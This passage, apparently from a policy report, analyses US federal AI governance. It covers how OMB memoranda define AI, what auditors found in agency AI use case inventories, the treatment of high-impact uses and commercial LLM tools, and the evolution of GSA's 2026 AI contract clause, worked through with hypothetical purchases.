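M-25-21 adopts the section 238(g) definition of AI and adds four technical notes on interpreting it. Under one note, no system is too simple to count as AI, regardless of its number of parameters, the type of model or the amount of data its developers used. Lee, Huffman and colleagues (2025) point out in *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements* that the Biden memorandum had the same wording. The note settles for American agencies whether simple systems count as AI, which the European Commission left in doubt. A credit score based on logistic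 regression with three weights counts, as does one based on boosted trees.

Another note narrows the definition by excluding robotic process automation (software that repeats a person's clicks and keystrokes), other systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules", and systems that learn only to repeat an observed practice exactly. A thermostat with fixed rules therefore doesn't count as AI, although a literal reading of section 238(g) would include it. The note also seems to exclude expert systems whose rules all come from specialists, though the European Commission counts early medical ones as AI. A program that applies 40 hand-written conditions to decide who gets housing support would not appear in the inventory, even if it rejected many applicants.

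This exclusion depends on who defined the rules, which is less clear when agencies use LLMs to write software. Suppose a programmer asks an LLM for a program that sorts benefit claims, and the LLM comes up with the 40 conditions. The finished program only follows rules, but no person defined them. Read literally, the note doesn't exclude this program, even if it is identical to one that a person wrote. OMB's notes don't cover this case. Agencies will probably look only at the finished program and leave it out of the inventory.

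### What auditors found

The early inventories were unreliable. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined the fiscal year 2022 inventories of 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, and three reported none. Only five of the 20 gave comprehensive information about every use. Others left out required details, such as a use's stage of development or whether the agency could release the entry to the public. Two inventories included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI.

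GAO recommended that 15 agencies correct their inventories. The Department of Homeland Security submitted its 2023 list in response, but GAO still found gaps in it.

An agency can also be missing from the inventory. According to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*, the Small Business Administration published its first inventory in March 2026, although it had used machine learning in 2021 to look for fraud in pandemic loan programmes. Its internal list for 2024 had 21 uses, but the government-wide list for that year has no entry from the agency. Officials told GAO that by March 2025 the agency had decommissioned or paused each use, or had never deployed it. However, the rules also cover planned and recently retired uses.

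GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) returned to the inventories of 11 agencies, whose entries rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Entries involving generative AI rose from 32 to 282, but GAO had to ask the agencies which entries those were. The Department of Veterans Affairs didn't reply in time, so GAO classified that department's entries itself. GAO judged the data reliable enough for a general overview of the number and type of uses, a lower standard than its 2023 audit applied to individual entries.

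### How much of the growth is new AI

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* says the number of entries more than doubled, from 1,757 in 2024 to 3,611 in 2025. The 2024 figure was probably an incomplete count, because OMB added submissions on a rolling basis and its *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* had reached 2,133 by 23 January 2025. The increase from 2,133 to 3,611 is 69%.

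Counts of the agencies that reported also differ. Government Executive says 56 agencies made submissions for 2025, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found entries from 41, the same number as in OMB's 2024 table. The other 15 may have submitted only a notice that they don't use AI, or a list of common commercial uses, which OMB collects separately.

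NASA accounts for 407 of the 1,478 additional entries. It was one of the two agencies with the most uses in fiscal year 2022, but reported only 18 for 2024 and then 425 for 2025. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's strategy and actual use had not changed much (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). The new list included research and development uses NASA had not reported before.

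OMB exempts basic and applied research from the inventory, with some exceptions, such as research meant to produce an AI application for the agency. Officials have read this exemption differently from year to year. NASA and the Department of Energy told GAO that their totals fell in 2024 because new guidance had clarified what counted as research and development. The Department of Energy had earlier attributed a rise in its 2023 total to a clarification of the same term. Its entries rose from 79 in 2024 to 340 in 2025.

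| Entries compared | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with the early 2024 count | 1,757 | 3,611 | 106% |
| All, with the later 2024 count | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69% |
| Without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 51% |
| Without NASA and Energy | 2,036 | 2,846 | 40% |

The Department of Energy hasn't said how much of its latest increase came from reporting, so the last row may remove some real growth. The remaining 40% may also include uses that agencies already had in 2024 but hadn't listed. A rule change, on the other hand, could have lowered the 2025 count. Most of the generative AI uses that GAO counted in 2024 supported internal work, such as summarising reports and improving written communications. In 2025 agencies could report many uses like these on a separate form, and those aren't included in the 3,611.

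The total is also a poor measure of AI in operation. By AI Analytics' count, agencies described 1,040 entries as deployed, 440 as pilots, 1,479 as not yet deployed and 314 as retired. The rest fit none of these groups. A better starting estimate of how much AI the civilian government runs is therefore about 1,000 uses, plus any on the separate forms.

### High-impact uses

The strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, which M-25-21 defines as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, health, safety, or access to credit and public services. An agency must test a high-impact use before deployment, assess its effects, monitor it and, where appropriate, let people appeal. The agency must stop a use that doesn't comply, unless its chief AI officer has waived the requirement.

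Agencies put 445 uses, or 12%, in this category for 2025. In 2024 they had put 351, or 16.5%, in the Biden administration's category of uses that affected rights or safety. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the 445, up from 145 the year before. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) put only two of its 447 entries in the category, although 89 of its entries support health and medical services.

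The Biden-era category covered AI that served to "control or significantly influence" an outcome, whereas the new one covers AI only if its output is a principal basis for the outcome. New York City narrowed its hiring law in a similar way. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the two years and found that 85% of those in the old category were also in the new one. Another 32 lost the label, including machine learning that sorts threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of these, the agency explained that the output was not the principal basis for a decision.

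Agencies decided that a further 110 entries were not high-impact, although M-25-21 presumes that uses with their purposes are. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that the principal-basis test is "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policy, said that officials could more easily judge whether AI played any part in a decision. Her test would cover more uses and be much harder to avoid. For example, an FBI analyst who reads every threat in the order a model ranks them still makes each decision, but the ranking determines which threats are read later.

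Agencies also leave many required answers blank. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about safeguards. AI Analytics found an established appeal process for 16 of the 445 uses and no answer for 317, though agencies don't have to answer for uses they haven't fully deployed. The public can't tell from a blank answer whether the safeguard exists.

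### Twenty uses on a separate form

For 2025, OMB listed twenty common uses that agencies may report collectively. The list includes writing first drafts, summarising long reports, generating code, sorting email, managing cybersecurity controls, planning travel routes and unlocking phones by facial recognition. If many offices do the same thing, the agency reports it once.

The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission published a completed copy of the form (OSHRC, 2025). Each line describes a use and gives examples of commercial products, such as ChatGPT and Gemini for first drafts and GitHub Copilot for code. An agency answers yes or no, names the product and estimates the number of licences or users. The commission answered yes to five of the twenty uses, each with 1 to 100 users, and no to both first drafts and code.

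OMB says AI is now so common in commercial software that it is "impracticable to require individualized reporting" of every instance. The Advancing American AI Act, like the government's purchasing rules, excludes common commercial products with embedded AI from its definition of an "AI system", and it gives word processors and map navigation as examples. But OMB concluded that agencies' statutory obligations didn't allow them to omit these uses entirely, so the list of twenty includes AI tools in word processors and AI map applications.

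The practical case for the shortcut is strong because a single line saves time for both officials and readers. A full entry has up to 23 fields, so a department with 300 offices that draft letters with an LLM could have to fill in 6,900 fields with nearly identical answers. Someone looking for the department's fraud detection model would then have to search through those 300 entries.

OMB chose the twenty uses because they are widespread, which has little to do with what the AI can do. The same form lists generating code and unlocking a phone, although generating code may involve one of the most capable models on the market. An agency could report both a tool that suggests the next line of a program and an agent that writes, tests and installs the whole program as code generation.

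### A leaf classifier and a coding model

Suppose an agriculture department uses two AI tools. The first is a small image classifier that a scientist trained on an office computer to tell healthy leaves from diseased ones. Four inspectors use it. The second is a frontier LLM, which 6,000 programmers and analysts use to write code. Neither use is high-impact.

The classifier needs its own entry in the inventory. The exemption for basic and applied research doesn't cover it, because the scientist built it for the department's own inspections. It also isn't too simple to count, and identifying plant disease isn't one of the twenty common uses. The LLM can go on the form under "Generating code using AI".

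| What the department reports | Leaf classifier | Coding LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | Its own entry | One line for all code generation |
| Fields to complete | Up to 23 | 3 |
| Problem it is meant to solve, and expected benefits | Yes | No |
| Data used to train or evaluate it | Yes | No |
| Whether it handles personal information | Yes | No |
| Stage of development and starting date | Yes | No |
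| Number of users | No | Yes, as an estimate |

The form has a field for the number of users, which the full entry lacks. In this example, that number is the best available clue that the LLM matters more than the classifier. But neither document has a field for the model's version, its training computation, its capability test results or what it may do without a person's approval.

If the coding use were high-impact, the LLM would need its own entry, with nine further fields on safeguards once the department had fully deployed it. Suppose programmers use the LLM to write the software that calculates farmers' disaster payments. The payments then depend on the LLM's output. But the department could argue that the LLM produced code, not decisions, and keep it on the form instead of giving it its own entry. The finished software might not be in the inventory at all, because it only applies fixed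 rules. A mistake by the LLM could then reduce thousands of payments, with no entry connecting the LLM to them.

Agencies don't have to use the shortcut. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys supplies and services for other agencies, published individual entries for Gemini, for its own staff chatbot and for USAi, a service that gives other agencies access to several models. These are the same kind of entry that GSA published for an image classifier that checks the quality of product photographs. Small models don't always get a full entry, since the list of twenty includes one kind of image classifier, which catalogues items in a storage room.

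The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) consists entirely of lines from the collective form. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant built on LLMs, appears on nine of the 11 lines, including the one for code. Each line gives the number of users only as 1 to 100, so the reader can't tell whether two people use Copilot for code or 90 do.

The form also hides much larger deployments. According to an HHS privacy assessment, ChatGPT will be available across all of the department's operating divisions. FedScoop found that HHS listed "xAI gov" for first drafts and for managing social media posts, but only on its separate list of common applications. The Department of Agriculture's file of individual entries is 131 kilobytes, while its collective list is 2.4 kilobytes (USDA, 2026).

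OMB could keep most of the saving and recover much of the lost detail by requiring each department to submit one full entry for each widely used product. Even if HHS had 20 such products, its inventory would grow only from 447 entries to 467. The entries would be more useful if departments also named the model and listed the actions it could take without approval.

### How often LLM products appear

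Government Executive searched the 2025 data for product names and found 102 use cases (2.8% of all entries) with a version of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 (0.7%) with Anthropic's Claude, most of them at the State Department and HHS. Taken at face value, these figures would suggest that leading LLMs are a small part of the government's AI use.

Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had reported deploying at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees, according to FedScoop. In summer 2026, FedScoop reported that millions of federal employees had been using ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude under government-wide deals. The inventory counts a chatbot with 10,000 users as one entry, the same as a classifier with four users.

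Product counts also depend on how agencies divide their work into entries. The International Trade Commission listed one product on nine lines of its form, while GSA gave Gemini one entry for drafting, data analysis and several other tasks. If every agency followed the commission's practice in its individual entries, Copilot's count would be several times higher even if the number of users stayed the same.

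The supplier's name is also often missing. AI Analytics' *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it* found that agencies had filled in the vendor field for only 115 of the 445 high-impact uses, where suppliers matter most. Some agencies wrote "Not available" or "Vendor proprietary" instead of a name. An entry that describes a "virtual assistant" from an unnamed supplier could involve a frontier model, and a search for "Claude" or "ChatGPT" would miss it.

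Even a complete list of names would not show how capable the models are, because one name can cover several generations of model. GSA's entries classify AI by type, with labels such as "Generative AI", "Agentic AI" and "Computer Vision", but these labels don't distinguish last year's small LLM from the best one available.

### Defence, intelligence and research

The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to take part in the inventory. Civilian agencies also leave out AI that is a component of a national security system. M-25-21 explains that other policies govern such systems. A public list of intelligence tools could also help foreign governments avoid them. But these exemptions leave out some of the government's most consequential uses of AI. Brookings cites *Wall Street Journal* reports that the Defense Department used Claude, through a contract with the software company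 Palantir, in the attack on Venezuela and the capture of Nicolás Maduro. The department didn't have to list that use, even in general terms.

Civilian uses can be missing from the public version too. An agency may report an entry to OMB but withhold it from publication if the law allows, though OMB doesn't let agencies withhold entries to avoid embarrassment. AI Analytics counted 24 withheld entries, 15 of them at NASA. Brookings says the inventories also don't cover AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project.

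The research exemption could matter more for frontier models. The Department of Energy (DOE) describes work on large AI models for science, energy and security on the same page where it publishes its inventory. The department can leave such a model out of the inventory while scientists are training it only to advance basic research, regardless of its capabilities. It must list the model once it is developing it for a particular agency application or has approved its transfer into operations.

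## The US government's contract clause for AI

Agencies can list in the federal inventory only what they know about their AI, and they often don't know which company's model is inside a product. A contract can require the supplier to tell them. In 2026 GSA, which sets up contracts that agencies across the government order from, wrote a standard AI clause (552.239-7001 in its acquisition regulation). The clause also limits what suppliers may do with government data.

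GSA published a draft of the clause in March, a second in June and the final text at the end of September. The March draft covered almost all machine learning. The June draft covered only LLMs and exempted those embedded in ordinary commercial software. The final clause also covers only LLMs, but it includes those in office software.

### The exclusion for embedded AI

The March draft took its definition of an AI system from the Advancing American AI Act. As quoted in JD Supra's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*, the definition covers any software that operates "in whole or in part" using machine learning or other forms of AI, so software with one small trained component qualifies. But the act excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors.

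OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-22, gives agencies two questions for deciding whether the exclusion applies:

1. Is the product widely available to the public, as opposed to specialised or customised for an agency?
2. Does it have substantial purposes other than AI?

If both answers are yes, the product is probably exempt. OMB's example is a common word processor that uses AI to suggest text and correct spelling. A word processor that people use mainly for its AI would probably not be exempt.

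The second question makes the exemption depend partly on how people use the product, which changes over time. A clerk who once typed letters and accepted an occasional suggestion may now type a two-line instruction and let the assistant write the whole letter. At some point the product stops being exempt, even though the clause and perhaps the contract haven't changed, and nobody is responsible for checking when that happens. The questions also don't cover what the AI can do or how sensitive the text is, so a spelling checker and a frontier model can both be embedded AI if the rest of the product is substantial enough.

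M-25-22 has a separate exemption for AI that a contractor chooses to use "incidentally" while doing the work. Agencies can still require contractors to disclose such use where they see a risk. The memorandum directs agencies to test the AI systems it covers before buying them, as far as practicable, and to monitor them afterwards. Contracts must also permanently bar suppliers from training commercial AI on an agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent.

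### The March draft

In *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, published on 6 March 2026, GSA told contracting officers to put the clause in every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", but did not define the phrase. Within 30 days of winning a contract, the supplier had to disclose all the AI systems it used to perform the work. It could use only American systems, with no components made, developed or controlled by non-US entities, whether Canadian or Chinese.

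The supplier was also responsible for any other company whose AI it provided or used, even if that company had not signed anything. The AI could not refuse a request because of the supplier's discretionary policies. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department the month before had been about such supplier-imposed limits.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of companies that sell commercial products and services to the government, objected that the draft would cover ordinary tools. The draft applied to AI that contractors used as well as AI they sold, and it dropped OMB's exemption for incidental use. The act's exclusion for embedded AI should have spared word processors, but it doesn't cover chatbots, because AI is their main purpose. A consultant who asked a chatbot to tidy a paragraph of a report would therefore have had to disclose the chatbot.

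The coalition distinguished incidental use, such as AI embedded in commercial tools, from supporting use, such as a custom workflow that helps a contractor without determining what it delivers. It wanted GSA to exempt both and apply the clause only where a supplier sells an AI system as a priced product on the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's catalogue of standing contracts. That rule would have been easy to apply, since GSA could decide most cases from the price list, but it would have left out some of the heaviest users of government data. For example, a contractor's use of an LLM to process every benefit claim and prepare files for its staff counts as supporting use, but that LLM may read far more personal information than a chatbot that an agency buys for 20 employees.

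### The June draft

GSA published the second draft on 17 June. It wanted comments before deciding whether to issue the clause as a deviation from its regulation, a formal rule or both, according to its *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the clause now applied to contracts under which an LLM would process government data.

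The March draft had already defined an LLM, although little in the draft depended on the term. Its definition, taken from a 2025 executive order, was a "generative AI model trained on vast, diverse datasets" that can give natural-language responses to prompts. This specifies a technique and a kind of output but no minimum level of ability.

| | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Any AI system under the Advancing American AI Act | LLMs that process government data |
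| Exemptions | Common commercial products with embedded AI | The same for LLMs, plus LLM functions "incidental" to the core requirement |
| Disclosure | All AI systems used, within 30 days of award | All LLMs and the companies behind them, by a date in the contract or within 120 days of starting work |
| Foreign components | Banned from every country | Banned if an adversary government directs or controls the company behind them |
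| Duties for other companies | The contractor answers for anyone whose AI it uses | Separate terms for developers, operators, integrators and service providers |

The June entries on exemptions, disclosure and foreign components are based on PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* (2026), which adds that suppliers had to "maximize" their use of LLMs from companies incorporated in the United States. A British model was therefore permitted but disfavoured.

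The draft covered less technology but more contracts. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) notes that it extended beyond the Multiple Award Schedule. Alston & Bird, a law firm, lists other government-wide contracts on which GSA intended to use the clause, including OASIS+, through which agencies buy professional services. The duties also became more detailed and easier to enforce for companies still covered, according to PilieroMazza, another law firm. But suppliers gained some protection, including an exception for trade secrets and a right to written notice and time to fix a problem before GSA ended a contract (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026).

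A hypothetical contractor that runs a benefits helpline shows what the narrower scope costs. It uses 30 products containing machine learning:

- 20 are common office products with embedded AI, including a word processor whose assistant staff use to write up callers' cases;
- six forecast call volumes, plan shifts and do similar jobs without touching callers' data;
- three are LLMs that read callers' messages;
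- one is speech recognition software that transcribes every call.

Five of the 30 handle callers' data: the word processor, the three LLMs and the speech recogniser. Under the March draft, the contractor discloses ten systems, four of which handle the data, so precision is 40% and recall is 80%. Under the June draft, it discloses only the three LLMs, so precision rises to 100% and recall falls to 60%. The contractor no longer has to disclose the speech recogniser because it isn't an LLM, though it processes every caller's name and medical history. Neither draft requires the contractor to disclose the word processor.

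### The comments of August

The comment period closed on 3 August, and many comments were about scope. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), called "processed by" ambiguous and complained that "common commercial product" was still undefined. Venable had also noted in *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) that the draft did not define "processed by" or "incidental". An LLM that summarises a file has clearly processed it, but a search tool that uses an LLM only to interpret the user's question and fetches the file by other means is harder to classify.

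ACT (2026), which represents app developers, welcomed the narrower scope but wanted GSA to base it on the amount and sensitivity of the government data involved. This would fit the clause's purpose better than an exemption based on how common a product is, but it would be harder to apply, since an agency often doesn't know when it buys a product what its staff will type into it.

Companies disagreed about which companies in the supply chain should have the duties. BSA, a software industry group, asked GSA to limit the clause to LLM developers and to widen the exception for commercial products. It argued that contractors cannot impose terms on the developers of the LLMs they use. Nvidia, which publishes open models, wrote instead that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". Each proposal would have moved duties away from the kind of company making it, but Nvidia's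 is closer to the clause's stated purpose. A developer that has published its weights may never see a government document or know that an agency is using its model. The PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, likewise called the duties for open-weight developers unworkable.

*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the "unbiased AI principles". Those principles come from the July 2025 order, which restricts agencies to LLMs that are truthful and politically neutral.

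### The final clause

GSA issued the final clause as a class deviation, which lets it depart from its regulation for a whole class of contracts without the usual rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It remains policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal rule, which would involve another round of public comment. In early October GSA had not set dates for the rulemaking.

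According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause applies only if the government is buying an LLM, a generative assistant, a chatbot, an agentic system, an "LLM-enabled document or productivity tool", or a similar product in which the LLM is a material feature. Government data must also go into the LLM or come out of it. The clause is automatically deleted from a contract if only the contractor's internal systems use an LLM, or if the product's LLM functions are neither required, nor accessed by the government, nor used on government data.

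This reverses how both drafts treated office software. The June draft exempted products that were common and had other purposes. Coverage under the final clause depends on whether the LLM is a material feature, so the clause will cover more products as suppliers build LLMs into ordinary software. Under the June exemption, the same trend would have hidden more of the government's LLM use.

By contrast, the exemption for internal use excludes the three LLMs that read helpline callers' messages, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. The contractor sells the agency a telephone service, and agency staff never use its software. The contractor would have disclosed these LLMs under both drafts. Other contract terms on confidentiality may still protect the callers, but to find out which models the contractor uses, the agency would have to think to ask.

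GSA largely accepted Nvidia's argument about suppliers. It dropped the four roles and applied the duties to subcontractors that handle government data. It also sorted open models into categories. A model is fully open if its developer has published its architecture, weights, code and data. Contractors don't have to pass on the terms about foreign control to the developers of these models. This exemption doesn't cover open-weight models, whose training code and data remain private. Many of the best-known downloadable LLMs, including the leading Chinese ones, are open-weight.

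Another new definition is for "government usage context", a phrase the March draft used without explaining. It means records that exist because the government used the LLM and that reveal how the government works or what it is doing. The definition includes records that are revealing only in combination, as the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman proposed at a hearing in July. For example, if an agency suddenly asks an LLM ten times as many questions about one country, a log of those questions could reveal a secret priority even if no single question did.

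A duty to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity has replaced the list of unbiased AI principles. But the government may still assess an LLM for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant. A supplier can't know either, so it could satisfy every other term and still lose the work if officials change how they interpret the phrase.

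### Four purchases

| Purchase | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word processor with a writing assistant | Probably exempt | Probably exempt | Covered if the assistant is a material feature and receives government data |
| Fraud model built on decision trees | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Protein model | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Coding agent built on an LLM | Covered | Covered, unless it counts as embedded | Covered |

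If staff use a word processor's AI assistant on official documents, the supplier must tell the agency within seven days about any material change that makes the assistant markedly more biased, less safe or less accurate, and within 72 hours about a material violation of the clause. The agency can probably avoid these requirements by switching the assistant off. It is less clear whether the clause applies if the agency needs only a word processor but leaves the assistant on. The agency doesn't require the LLM, which is a reason to delete the clause, but its staff use the LLM on government data, which is a reason to keep it. A ministry worried about confidential drafts would want to keep the clause.

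**The fraud model** uses decision trees to flag suspicious benefit claims. Under the March draft, its supplier would have had to disclose it, keep out foreign components and give the government a way to trace its decisions. Neither the June draft nor the final clause imposes these duties for this model, even if a false alarm can stop a family's payments. M-25-22 still covers the purchase, so the agency should test the model and stop the supplier from training commercial AI on the agency's claims data, but it has to write those terms itself. The final clause would probably apply if the supplier added an LLM to explain each alarm in plain English, because the explanations look like a material feature, at least if investigators read them before stopping a payment. The supplier could have called them incidental under the June draft. The decision trees would still do the flagging, and the clause's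 tests of the LLM would not measure how often the trees were wrong.

Some protein models have much the same architecture as LLMs, but they are trained on amino acid sequences and generate new ones. Because they don't produce natural-language responses, they fall outside the executive order's definition of an LLM, however capable or dangerous they are. M-25-22 might not apply either, because it exempts AI that agencies buy to carry out research. A health agency could therefore buy a model that can help design a pathogen without the clause or the memorandum applying. Image generators also fall outside the definition because they respond with pictures. A general model that generates both text and images falls within it, so two services that produce identical pictures can have different duties.

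If the agency buys the coding agent for its own programmers, the final clause explicitly covers it as an agentic system. The March draft would also have required the agent to summarise its intermediate steps, which is useful when software edits files and runs commands unsupervised. The June draft was less clear about whether the agent was covered. Many programmers use agents inside a code editor, which is widely available and has substantial purposes besides AI, so under OMB's two questions the agent could have been exempt, along with the spelling checker in a word processor.

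The result also depends on who uses the agent. Suppose a contractor uses it to write the agency's payment software and delivers only the finished code. The March draft would have required the contractor to disclose the agent. The final clause normally treats the agent as an internal tool, even though the agent's mistakes end up in the government's software. The agency might also leave the agent out of its inventory if it doesn't know the contractor used one.

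### Testing a model the government has bought

The clause treats an LLM that answers questions about parking permits the same as a frontier model. This suits a rule about data, because a weak model can leak a document as easily as a strong one, but it doesn't much help an official who wants to know where the most capable models are in use. Under the March draft, suppliers would have sent each disclosure to the contracting officer for that order, not to a central register, and would not have had to report a model's training computation or test results. If officers forwarded the name and version of each LLM to OMB, it could fill in some of the inventory's blank fields with little extra work for suppliers.

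The government's right to run automated assessments of a supplier's LLM may prove more useful. The assessments can cover bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". That last phrase is broad enough to include skill in cyberattacks, for which testing is voluntary under the June executive order. However, the contractual right applies only to LLMs that agencies buy, usually after their public release. The March version also covered the system "as deployed and configured for government users", so testers would assess the model with its safeguards on, and a low score could mean that the safeguards worked rather than that the model lacked the skill.
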